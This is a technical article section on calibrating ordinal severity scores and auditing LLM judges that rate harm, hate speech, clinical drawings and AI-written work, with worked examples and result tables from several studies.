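For right and wrong answers, an increasing map can calibrate any score without harming a good ranking. The same approach works for severity levels if the chance that a message reaches each level never falls as a single score rises. A four-level scale then needs three increasing maps, which turn the score into the chances of minor or above, serious or above, and critical. If the maps are exact, they give the true distribution of levels at each score, so the top level and the mean are calibrated too.

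The three maps also have to be consistent, because a message can't be more likely to be critical than to be serious or above. Fitting Platt scaling separately at each threshold can violate this. Suppose the fitted log-odds at score *s* are *s* for serious or above and 2*s* − 2 for critical. At a score of 3, this gives a 95% probability of serious or above and a 98% probability of critical, which is impossible. Proportional-odds regression, a standard model for ordered levels, avoids this problem by using the same slope at every threshold.

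Isotonic distributional regression amounts to running isotonic regression at every threshold on the same labelled messages, and it does not require a common slope. Here is the result for six messages sorted by score.

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level | none | serious | minor | critical | serious | critical |
| Chance of minor or above | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
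| Chance of serious or above | 0 | .5 | .5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | .5 | .5 | 1 |

At the serious threshold, message 2 is above the cutoff and message 3 is below it, so the method pools them at .5. At the critical threshold, it pools messages 4 and 5. The chances never rise from one threshold to the next, and this is true for any data. With the messages numbered in order of score, the output for message *i* is

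chance = max over *a* ≤ *i* of [min over *b* ≥ *i* of (share of messages *a* to *b* that reach the threshold)]

Every critical message is also serious or above, so in any run, the share of messages that are critical can't exceed the share that are serious or above. Taking minimums and maximums preserves this order, so the curves can touch but not cross.

Henzi and colleagues prove that the result is threshold calibrated on the labelled data. They also prove that, at every threshold, no other set of probabilities that respects the order has a lower Brier score or log loss on those data. These properties are harder to guarantee for new messages, as with ordinary isotonic regression. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) proves that the squared error shrinks as *n*^(−2/3), where *n* is the number of labels. Cutting the squared error to a quarter therefore takes about eight times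 as many labels.

Calibration maps that ignore the order of the severity levels are riskier with few labels. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) found in *CORDIAL* that vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration, with only 20 labels, often gave a lower prediction for a higher level.

### When no single score is enough

The argument fails if messages differ in how spread out their possible levels are. For example, a request for chemistry instructions might be equally likely to be a harmless one from a student or a critical one from an attacker. An insulting post might be equally likely to be minor or serious.

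| Message | Mean severity | Minor or above | Serious or above | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half none, half critical | 1.5 | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| Half minor, half serious | 1.5 | 1 | .5 | 0 |

Both messages have a mean of 1.5, so any map from the mean gives them the same chance of being critical. If they are equally common, the calibrated value is .25, which is wrong for both. More labels won't help, because the mean doesn't distinguish the two messages.

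A different score could give the two messages different values, but an increasing map from that score still couldn't give the right probabilities at every threshold. The chemistry request is more likely to be critical, and the insult is more likely to be at least minor. Whichever message scores higher, the order is wrong at one of these thresholds, where an increasing map can at best give both messages the same probability. So the binary result carries over only when the same order is correct at every threshold.

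Ruling out distributions with two peaks doesn't solve the problem. Probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 have a single peak and also a mean of 1.5, but the chance of critical is 12.5%, compared with 0 for the insult.

One remedy is to give isotonic distributional regression several scores for each message, such as the classifier's raw probability at each threshold. The method then requires one message to have higher chances than another only if it is at least as high on every score. The chemistry request is higher than the other message at the critical threshold and lower at the minor one, so the method doesn't force the two into any order. But fewer comparisons mean less pooling. If no two messages are comparable, the method reproduces each label with complete certainty.

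The spread also matters for deciding which ratings to send to a person. Both messages have a 50% chance of being at their most likely level, and both have the same entropy, a common measure of uncertainty. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, instead add up *p*(1 − *p*) over the thresholds. The chemistry request gets 0.75 and the insult 0.25, so the request goes to a reviewer first. On 23 tabular datasets, with no language models involved, this measure was significantly better than entropy at finding errors when the evaluation counted both how often the predicted level was wrong and how far it was from the true level.

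### Rare critical messages

Even when one score is enough, an overall measure of ranking accuracy can be high when a classifier fails at the most severe level. Suppose that of 1,000 messages, 600 contain no harm, 300 minor harm, 90 serious harm and 10 critical harm. A classifier rates all ten critical messages as harmless and every other message correctly.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% |
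| Mean absolute error | 0.03 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.96 |
| Concordance | 0.97 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.90 |
| AUROC, minor or above | 0.99 |
| AUROC, serious or above | 0.93 |
| AUROC, critical | 0.30 |

The problem is visible only in the AUROC at the critical threshold. Of the 270,900 pairs of messages from different levels, 9,900 include a critical message, so those pairs have little effect on concordance. Gneiting and Walz's coefficient is still high, at 0.95, because the critical threshold has less than 3% of the weight.

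The ranked probability score has the same weakness. A classifier that uses the overall share of each level as its prediction for every message scores 0.34. Detecting critical messages perfectly would lower the score only to 0.32, an improvement of about 6%. The failure doesn't show up in calibration either, because a classifier that gives every message a 1% chance of being critical is perfectly calibrated at that threshold.

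A test report should therefore give the results for each threshold separately. Another option is to compute the mean absolute error for each true level and average the four results. In the example, this raises the error from 0.03 to 0.75. A developer who knows how serious errors are at each threshold can also weight the thresholds in the ranked probability score.

None of this makes up for having too few critical examples. With only ten, an AUROC of 0.80 at the critical threshold has a standard error of about 0.08, so the true value could easily be 0.65 or 0.95. The recalibration map for that threshold also depends on those ten messages, however many harmless ones the labelled data contain. Collecting more critical examples helps, but the map must then correct for critical messages being more common in the sample than in use.

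### Training losses that use the order

Log loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends only on the probability of the true level. If a critical message gets a 50% chance of critical, log loss is the same whether the other 50% is on serious or on none. *Non-parametric Uni-modality Constraints for Deep Ordinal Classification* (2019) uses a similar pair of predictions to argue for losses that account for the order of the levels. The ranked probability score gives a penalty of 0.25 if the other 50% is on serious and 0.75 if it is on none.

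Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so a model trained on enough data can learn the right probabilities even though the loss ignores the order of the severity levels. *Unimodality-Promoting Regularized Learning for Ordinal Regression* makes this point about a broad class of losses. Order-aware losses are most likely to help when training data are scarce.

One approach replaces each label with a distribution that falls off with distance from the true level. With weights of e^(−distance²), a message labelled minor becomes 21% none, 57% minor, 21% serious and 1% critical. This teaches the model that serious is closer to minor than critical is, but it can also cause underconfidence, because the model learns to state 57% even for a message that is certainly minor.

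In *Calibration of Ordinal Regression Networks*, Kim, Chung and Jang (2024) combined these softened labels with a penalty on the model's logits. For each pair of neighboring levels, the penalty grows when the level farther from the true one has the higher logit. This pushes the output toward a single peak. They called the loss ORCU and described their study as the first to address calibration and order together. Here are some of their results for a set of faces in eight age groups and a set of medical images with four severity levels.

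| Training loss | Faces: ECE | Faces: single-peaked outputs | Medical: ECE | Medical: single-peaked outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.336 | 85% | 0.130 | 98% |
| Softened labels by distance | 0.073 | 99% | 0.164 | 100% |
| Label smoothing | 0.189 | 67% | 0.059 | 78% |
| ORCU | 0.058 | 100% | 0.085 | 100% |

Label smoothing moves a little probability from the true level equally to all the others, ignoring their order. It had the lowest ECE on the medical images, even though more than a fifth of its outputs had several peaks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ECE's weaknesses when class sizes are unequal, and prefer an error averaged over levels, on which ORCU did best. But they report values of 0.52 to 0.71 for that error, which under its usual definition can't exceed 0.5 on a four-level scale. Since it is unclear what those figures measure, ECE is the safer guide here. The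 ECE results show that having a single peak and being well calibrated are separate properties.

Some order-aware losses are lower for false certainty than for the true probabilities. Haas and Hüllermeier give the example of an item that is equally likely to have any of three levels, such as none, minor and serious. If the loss is the average distance between the stated and true levels, stating the true probabilities gives an average loss of 8/9, while putting all the probability on minor gives 2/3. The ranked probability score avoids this problem, with an average loss of 4/9 for the true probabilities and 2/3 for certainty about minor.

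In their experiments, the squared earth mover's distance, which has the same formula as the ranked probability score, gave the best calibration of the losses compared. Its ECE was 0.017, while models trained with log loss had ECEs between 0.040 and 0.067. A loss based on weighted kappa tied for the best kappa but had the worst ECE, 0.070. However, the models trained with log loss were better at giving their errors low confidence, and most of these differences were statistically significant.

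Haas and Hüllermeier attribute narrow, single-peaked probability distributions to the order-aware losses. The expected squared earth mover's distance is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so minimizing it shouldn't make predictions narrower than the true distribution. With this loss, the narrowing probably comes from how models learn from limited data. When the goal is to find errors, training with log loss and recalibrating afterward may work better than choosing the loss with the lowest ECE.

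Other methods force the distribution over levels to have a single peak. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (2024) describes a model that outputs one number between 0 and 1 and uses it as the parameter of a binomial distribution over the levels. On the harm scale, a mean of 1.5 then always implies a 12.5% probability of critical, which is far too low for the chemistry request and too high for the insult.

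How much harm this does depends on the data. *Approximately Unimodal Likelihood Models for Ordinal Regression* (2025) found that many real datasets with ordered labels are mostly single-peaked, and proposes models that allow some exceptions. Haas and Hüllermeier consider the assumption of a single peak reasonable for levels that divide up a continuous quantity, such as age, but arbitrary for levels that an assessor assigns. Harm ratings usually come from assessors, and assessors who disagree about whether a message is a joke may well choose opposite ends of the scale.

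Training on the annotators' disagreement preserves this information. *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression* (2025) uses this approach for images of vocal fold injuries. For each threshold, the target is the share of annotators who rated the image above it, and the loss is the sum of the log losses over all thresholds. If half the annotators choose "none" and half choose "critical", all three targets are 50%.

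Whether a model can match those targets depends on its output layer. The vocal fold study applies the loss to two existing designs. CORAL computes one score and adds a fixed offset for each threshold, so a higher threshold never gets a higher probability than a lower one. However, it can't fit both the chemistry request and the insult. OR-CNN has a separate output for each threshold and can fit both, but it can give "critical" a higher probability than "serious or above".

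## Audits of language models that rate severity and quality

An LLM judge usually gives each text a single rating, such as 4 out of 5, without a probability for each level. Comparing these ratings with human ones can show whether the judge ranks texts correctly and whether its ratings are too high or too low, but not whether a stated probability of serious harm is correct. The audits below all compare ratings, not probabilities. The largest covers the quality of written work, and the others cover the severity of dangerous technical content, signs of cognitive impairment, hate speech and harmful counseling.

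### The quality of AI-written work

The example of the paralegal worker and the judge whose scores were all four points too low comes from an audit by Lyu and Thompson. Their data come from a survey in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The workers used the same scale as in the example, where 7 or more out of 9 means the response is acceptable without edits. The test set has 4,501 ratings.

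Lyu and Thompson tested 33 judge configurations built on six families of models. Many differ only in their prompt or training, so they amount to far fewer than 33 independent tests. They measured ranking by pair accuracy, the concordance between a judge's ratings and the workers' ratings of responses to the same task. Ties again count as half, and chance is 0.5.

Every configuration ranked better than chance, and 25 of the 33 had a pair accuracy of at least 0.60. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the share the judges rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, with a median of 43.9%.

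| Judge | Pair accuracy | Average rating minus workers' | Share rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, responses shown together | 0.601 | −2.47 | 21.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, responses shown together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, one response at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
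| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

The judges with the most extreme acceptance rates, Claude Opus and Llama, both had a pair accuracy below 0.60. GPT-5.4-mini had a pair accuracy above 0.60, but its ratings were still at the wrong level. Claude Opus and the fine-tuned Qwen model that saw one response at a time ranked responses equally well, but their average ratings were 4.4 points apart on a nine-point scale.

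GPT-OSS's average rating was almost the same as the workers', but it accepted far too many responses because its ratings were bunched near the cutoff. The workers' average was 6.97, so a judge that rated every response 7 would nearly match that average and still accept every response.

Llama gave nearly every response an 8, so it scored the two responses differently in only 5.1% of pairs. It ordered 63.1% of those pairs correctly. Ignoring ties would therefore make it look as good as the median judge, whose pair accuracy was also 63.1%.

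Across the 32 configurations that rated almost every response, the correlation between pair accuracy and the judge's average error was −0.22. If these were 32 independent judges, the 95% interval would run from about −0.53 to 0.14, so the true correlation could be moderate or zero. The contrasts between individual judges are stronger evidence that a judge can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

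Combining five samples from one model, or the ratings of three judges, typically still left ratings 1.3 to 1.5 points too low. Averaging reduces random errors but not an error that all the ratings share.

### Choosing a judge by its ranking

People often choose the LLM judge that agrees best with human rankings. To find out how much this increases error, Lyu and Thompson randomly split the test tasks in half 1,000 times. Each time, they used one half to choose a judge and the other to measure its error.

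| Basis for choosing the judge | Error in the share rated acceptable | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest pair accuracy | 10.5 points | 0.657 |
| Smallest error in average rating | 17.3 points | 0.546 |
| Smallest error in the share rated acceptable | 5.8 points | 0.639 |

Choosing a judge by the acceptance share nearly halved the error but lowered pair accuracy by 0.018. This method needs no extra data, since measuring pair accuracy also requires human ratings. Choosing by average rating did worst because it picked GPT-OSS every time. These results apply only to this set of judges, and Lyu and Thompson had already examined them on the same test data.

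The errors also affect conclusions about occupations. Workers found most of the responses acceptable in 68.7% of the 307 occupations with enough ratings, while Claude Opus did so in only 0.3%. GPT-OSS disagreed with the workers on 30.9% of the occupations, hardly better than the 31.3% that would result from assuming most responses are acceptable in every occupation.

### Order within tasks and across tasks

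Changing the prompt improved the fine-tuned Qwen judge's ranking of responses to the same task but worsened its ranking of tasks. The original prompt showed one response at a time and asked 35 survey questions about it. The new prompt showed all the responses to a task together, usually five, and asked only for the rating. It also included an example task with workers' ratings.

| Measure | One response at a time | Responses together |
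|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy within tasks | 0.596 | 0.658 |
| Rank correlation with workers, single responses | 0.214 | 0.263 |
| Correlation with workers, task averages | 0.215 | 0.096 |
| Correlation with workers, occupation averages | 0.254 | 0.087 |

Lyu and Thompson then repeated the comparison on 4,646 other ratings. They had specified beforehand how large the changes in the three correlations had to be to count as a replication, and all three were large enough.

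The conflict here is between ranking responses to the same task and ranking different tasks, much like the earlier difference between ranking answers within a question and across questions. The paper describes it as a conflict between ranking responses and getting averages right, but a correlation between averages doesn't depend on their level, so it also measures a kind of order. The overall level improved, with the average error going from +1.21 to −0.65 and the share rated acceptable falling from about 90% to 51.0%, which is closer to the workers' 61.1%.

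This is probably because a judge that sees the responses together rates them relative to each other. If it gives the best response to every task an 8 and the worst a 4, a task with five poor responses gets about the same average as one with five good responses. Consistent with this, the share of score variance between tasks fell from 29.5% to 11.8%.

The same change of prompt improved the rank correlation for single responses in all six models that Lyu and Thompson tested. The correlations for task and occupation averages clearly fell in only two, which were the same Qwen model after one and two rounds of fine-tuning. The drop may therefore be specific to that model.

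Lyu and Thompson got some of both benefits by keeping the original prompt's scores but reassigning them within each task to match the new prompt's ranking. This left every average unchanged and raised the rank correlation for single responses from 0.214 to 0.228, about a quarter of the full gain.

### How much the quality audit can show

Each response has only one worker rating, so a disagreement could be the worker's error or the judge's. Random errors by workers pull both pair accuracy and AUROC toward 0.5. But if those errors were equally likely to be too high or too low, they would not shift the average rating, so they would not explain the large errors in level. The occupation averages are much less certain. Lyu and Thompson estimate the reliability of these averages at only 0.09, where 1 would mean no noise, so correlations with them are hard to interpret.

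The best judge ranked responses only slightly better than a simple regression on the words in each response, which had no information about the task or occupation. The judge's pair accuracy was 0.658, compared with 0.643 for the regression. The regression had an advantage over most of the judges because it learned from 36,649 worker ratings. It may also have learned to recognize the style of the better AI models, since the same models wrote the training and test responses.

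The audit shows that current judges' modest ranking accuracy on this task is a poor indicator of whether they get the level right. No judge ranked responses very well, so the audit can't show how often an excellent ranker would also get the level right.

### Dangerous technical content

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score other models' responses to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on two scales from 0 to 100. The defense score is higher when a model holds out better against a user who keeps pressing for the information, and the harm score is higher when a reply contains more complete and usable dangerous content. Three experts scored 50 conversations for defense and 50 replies for harm without seeing GPT-4o-mini's scores.

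| Score | Rank correlation with experts | Experts' average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 0.777 | 58.7 | 82.5 |
| Harm | 0.627 | 42.0 | 60.4 |

The judge scored defense 23.8 points too high, which made the models look safer than they were, and harm 18.4 points too high, which made their replies look more dangerous than they were.

The size of the error also depended on how serious the experts considered each item. These are the median differences between the judge's score and the experts' average:

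| Experts' verdict | Defense | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge made the same numerical error on both the defense and harm scores. It raised the lowest scores most, which compressed both scales toward the top. Unsafe conversations have low defense scores, while safe replies have low harm scores, and Jin and colleagues describe the two scores as failing in opposite directions. Subtracting 23.8 from every defense score would not correct the compression, because the typical unsafe conversation would still score about 22 points too high and the typical safe one about 20 points too low.

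Random error could produce some of this pattern, because some of the experts' lowest scores will be too low by chance. Grouping the conversations by the judge's own verdict tests this explanation, since random error in the judge's scores would make the difference smallest for the conversations it called unsafe. The average difference was instead largest for those, at 40 points, compared with 31 for those it called borderline and 17 for those it called safe, so the squeezing of defense scores is probably real.

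Some of the error may come from the experts, one of whom was stricter than the other two and never used the top of the harm scale. Stretching that expert's harm scores to cover the full range reduced the judge's error from 18.4 to 15.4 points. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a small model from 2024, and newer judges may do better.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge is good enough to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. They have strong evidence that it is not good enough to measure absolute risk. Its ability to rank models is less certain, because the experts' scores test only how well it ranks individual conversations and replies. The estimate of the harm correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.79, because it is based on only 50 items.

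### Ratings pulled toward the middle

People who rate on a scale often avoid its ends, a habit psychologists call central tendency. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested whether models do the same when scoring a test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Lower scores indicate more severe impairment. The test set had 597 drawings, about 100 at each score.

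GPT-5 was within one level of the human score on 92% of the drawings, about the same as the 91% for the best image classifier trained on this task. But its errors were concentrated at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0. It gave a 4 to 60 of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5, and a 5 to only 22 of them.

At the ends of a scale, a rater can only err toward the middle, so any imperfect rater will show some of this pattern. The trained classifier erred toward the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. Central tendency therefore seems real but weaker than the counts at the two ends suggest.

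Zhang and colleagues measured distance from the human scores rather than rank correlation, but their counts also give some evidence of how well GPT-5 ranked the drawings. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that humans had scored 4 and to 22 that humans had scored 5. Its top rating therefore didn't separate the two levels, and relabelling its ratings couldn't fix this. At the bottom of the scale, it gave a 0 to only two drawings that humans had scored 1, so its zeros were informative even though it used them too rarely.

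Models with similar average error can differ widely in how often they put cases on the wrong side of a cutoff. A human score of 3 or below on a drawing counts as possible impairment. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.67 levels on average, and GPT-5.4's by 0.75. But GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that humans had scored 4 or 5, compared with 55% for GPT-5.4.

Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt helped GPT-5 more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The share of true 5s it scored correctly rose from 22% to 52%, while the share of true 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical terms, in case these made the model cautious, but the share of true 5s it scored correctly fell to 5%.

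### Hate speech and steps that are out of order

In Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), *Rating the Raters*, nine language models answered ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide, and most have five possible answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The analysis uses a Rasch model, which separates the comment, the question and the rater:

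ln(chance of answer k ÷ chance of answer k − 1) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − strictness of the rater − threshold for step k

A question is difficult if raters agree with it only for very hateful comments. A strict rater needs more evidence before choosing a more hateful answer. Sachdeva and Boudol call this strictness the rater's severity, which is different from the severity of a comment. The thresholds show how a question's answers divide the scale.

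Suppose a question has three answers, "disagree", "neither" and "agree", and the other terms cancel out for some comment. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the chances of the three answers are 21%, 58% and 21%. Swapping the thresholds changes the chances to 42%, 16% and 42%. When the thresholds are out of order, "neither" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is.

The average rating still rises with the hatefulness of the comment even when the thresholds are out of order, so a model can rank comments well while its middle ratings mean little. The results fit this pattern. The hatefulness scores estimated from the nine models had a rank correlation of 0.916 with those estimated from human ratings, but the thresholds for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order.

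Measuring agreement among the models did not reveal the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.758 for violence, 0.723 for dehumanization and 0.547 for genocide. The questions may be partly at fault, since a comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't. The researchers who created the data set had found similar problems with human ratings, and merged the answers to these three questions into two levels.

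Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the same scale as human raters, using 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each. All nine models chose more hateful answers more readily than the median human. Given the same comment and question, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

No single shift of the ratings would correct these errors, because they varied with the question and with the group a comment was about. The models labeled comments hate speech too often overall, but they generally labeled them dehumanizing, violent or genocidal too rarely. For example, 65.2% of people considered one insult to an immigrant dehumanizing, compared with 22.2% of the models. All nine models gave hateful ratings to comments about Muslims more readily than their overall strictness would predict, and they generally did so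 less readily for comments about gay people. Such differences can also put comments about different groups in the wrong order.

The order of the questions also affected how strict the models were. Most became stricter when the prompt began with the question about genocide and ended with the one about sentiment, though the change was statistically significant for only four. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two answers fell by almost half. A correction fitted on human ratings may therefore stop working if someone reorders the questions.

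### One cutoff on a scale of harm

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that act as mental health counselors. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in their replies from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and a rating of 2 or more counted as a safety failure. To check GPT-4o-mini's ratings, two experts judged whether each of 100 dialogues was harmful, but not how harmful it was.

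The judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the dialogues and with the other on 80.0%. These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the dialogues were harmful. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, which exclude dialogues where the expert was neutral.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with a clear verdict | 91 | 90 |
| Harmful according to the expert | 82 | 67 |
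| Judge agreed with the expert | 79 | 72 |
| Harmless dialogues that the judge called harmful | 5 of 9 | 14 of 23 |

Expert A rated 82 of the 91 dialogues harmful, so calling every dialogue harmful would have matched expert A more often than the judge did. The judge's chance-corrected agreement was 0.33 with expert A and 0.39 with expert B, where 1 is perfect. The judge rarely missed a harmful dialogue, but it called more than half of the harmless ones harmful.

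Lee and colleagues consider this good evidence that the severity scale captures clinically meaningful distinctions. But yes-or-no verdicts at one cutoff can't show whether dialogues rated 4 are worse than those rated 3, or whether either rating is at the right level. The cutoff also matters a great deal, because the main results, failure rates of 91.4% to 99.7% for eight chatbots, count every rating of 2 or more as a failure.

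A different judge would probably have produced different failure rates. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate the same replies to check whether GPT-4o-mini favored chatbots from its own developer. They found no sign that it did, but the two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot. Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in how the chatbots behaved, but that doesn't explain why two judges would disagree about the same reply. The judges may rank the replies similarly and differ only in how bad a reply must be to count as harmful, or they may rank the replies differently. Correlating their ratings on the full scale from 1 to 5 would help show which is true.

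## Experiments that calibrate ordered ratings

The audits found ratings that were too harsh, too lenient or clustered in part of the scale. Users with human labels can try to correct these errors without retraining the model. Researchers tested several corrections in 2026, but these had different targets, and a correction that succeeds at one may not achieve what a user needs.

### CORDIAL's five adjustments

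CORDIAL, a method by Wang and colleagues, corrects the probabilities that a language model gives to the levels of an ordered scale. It treats them as a noisy reading of the true level and describes the noise with five numbers:

- Temperature makes the probabilities less or more extreme.
- Offset *d* moves the whole reading up or down the scale.
- Gain *s* stretches a compressed scale or shrinks an exaggerated one.
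- Concentration *κ* controls how closely the corrected probabilities cluster.
- Strength *ρ* is the weight of the reading against the base rates, which are the overall shares of the levels in the labelled data.

Temperature matters because the most likely level had an average probability of 92% to 96%, but for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, that level was correct for only 66% to 75% of product reviews.

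After adjusting the temperature, the method gives each level *y* a center at *s* × *y* + *d*. It spreads the probability of *y* around that center, with each level *z* getting a weight of e^(−κ(*z* − center)²), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Then

corrected probability of *z* = *ρ* × (sum over *y* of the reading's probability of *y* × the weight of *z*) + (1 − *ρ*) × base rate of *z*

Suppose a model is almost certain that a message is minor (level 1 on the harm scale), but such messages tend to be half a level worse than that. With *d* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *κ* = 1, the center is 1.5, so minor and serious get 44% each, and none and critical get 6% each. If the base rates are 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and *ρ* is 0.9, the corrected probabilities are 11% none, 43% minor, 41% serious and 5% critical.

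A simpler correction only mixes the model's reading with the base rates. For this message, it could never give "serious" more than 9%, the base rate. Most of the probability it takes from "minor" would move in the wrong direction, to "none".

A second version of CORDIAL replaces the reading with its mean and spreads probability around a single center. The earlier chemistry request was equally likely to be harmless or critical, but this second version would rate it as probably minor or serious. The version above can keep the peaks at both harmless and critical.

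Wang and colleagues prove that neither version reverses two ordered readings. One reading is higher than another if it gives at least as much probability to every threshold, such as serious or above. The proof has three steps:

1. Raising a center from *c* to *c*′ multiplies the weight of level *z* by a factor proportional to e^(2κ(*c*′ − *c*)*z*). This factor grows with *z*, so probability moves up the scale.
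2. Because the gain is positive, higher levels have higher centers. A higher reading therefore puts more weight on high centers, or has a higher mean.
3. Mixing in the base rates adds the same amount to both results, which leaves their order unchanged.

The readings also have to stay in order after the temperature adjustment, as near-certain readings of different levels always do. The proof doesn't show that the model's original order was right.

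### Results on star ratings and sentiment

Wang and colleagues tested CORDIAL on Amazon reviews of music, beauty products and software, with the reviewer's star rating as the true level. They also used CMU-MOSEI, a set of transcribed video segments with seven levels of sentiment. The readings came from three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

The full method averages over many plausible values of the five numbers instead of choosing one set. It then combines the result with temperature scaling, vector scaling and proportional-odds regression. To isolate the effect of the five adjustments, Wang and colleagues also tested that combination without them. These are some of the log losses for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better:

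| Method | Beauty, 20 labels | Beauty, 200 labels | MOSEI, 20 labels | MOSEI, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.052 | 2.052 | 5.806 | 5.806 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.766 | 0.743 | 1.682 | 1.662 |
| Vector scaling | 0.953 | 0.593 | 1.729 | 1.283 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 1.181 | 0.539 | 2.020 | 1.221 |
| Combination without the five adjustments | 0.654 | 0.551 | 1.383 | 1.183 |
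| CORDIAL | 0.596 | 0.541 | 1.330 | 1.172 |

Assigning every level the same probability gives a log loss of 1.61 on a five-level scale and 1.95 on a seven-level scale. The uncorrected readings did worse than this on both datasets shown, as did Dirichlet calibration with 20 labels on MOSEI. Most of the improvement came from making any correction to the extreme probabilities. The five adjustments added a smaller gain, though CORDIAL with 20 labels did as well as the combination without those adjustments did with 28 to 54 labels.

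Across the four models, four datasets and five label counts from 5 to 100, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss in 76 of 80 settings. In the other four, its log loss was at most 0.006 above the lowest.

With 20 labels, vector scaling reversed some neighboring levels in 45% to 80% of fits, depending on the dataset, and Dirichlet calibration did so in 45% to 70%. These percentages include only reversals that changed a threshold probability by more than 5 percentage points. CORDIAL had such reversals in at most 10% of fits. It can still produce them because the full method includes vector scaling, which the proof doesn't cover.

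None of these data concern harm severity. A star rating records the reviewer's own opinion, while a harm rating usually comes from an assessor applying a policy. Reviewers also differed in how they used the stars. For reviewers with at least eleven earlier reviews, adding a separate offset for each person lowered log loss by 0.044 to 0.100. A map fitted to one group of assessors may therefore be wrong for another.

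### Matching the distribution of ratings

Many LLM judges give only a rating, without probabilities. Streaming quantile matching replaces each judge rating with the human rating at the same position in the distribution. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, adapted it from a method for making scores on different exams comparable. The rule is

new rating = lowest human rating whose cumulative share is at least the cumulative share of the judge's rating

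Here is an example with five levels.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings | 10% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| Judge's cumulative share | 10% | 40% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Human ratings | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| Human cumulative share | 5% | 15% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| New rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The judge gave 80% of items a 3 or lower, and humans gave 80% a 4 or lower, so every 3 becomes a 4. The new ratings are 10% twos, 30% threes, 40% fours and 20% fives. This is close to the human distribution but not identical, because all items with the same judge rating must get the same new rating. "Streaming" means the method updates the shares after each new label.

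Subasic and colleagues compared 17 correction methods on five datasets of AI-written text, all rated from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. These are median results on items not used to fit the methods. The distance is the average number of levels that ratings would have to move to match the human distribution.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
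|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | about 0.77 | about 0.36 | about 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Average of the nearest labelled items | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching clearly beat the other methods in the table only at matching the distribution, which it is designed to do. Isotonic regression matched the distribution slightly worse than no correction did. It estimates the average human rating for each judge rating, and averages vary less than individual ratings, so its output is bunched toward the middle.

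The corrections improved the scale of the ratings but not their order. Pooled over methods and datasets, the median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 and the median Kendall correlation was 0.450, both before and after correction. Subasic and colleagues say that any map that never reverses the order must leave these correlations unchanged. But such a map can create ties, which can change the correlations. In the example, the judge's 4s and 5s both become 5. Individual correlations may therefore have changed even though the medians did not.

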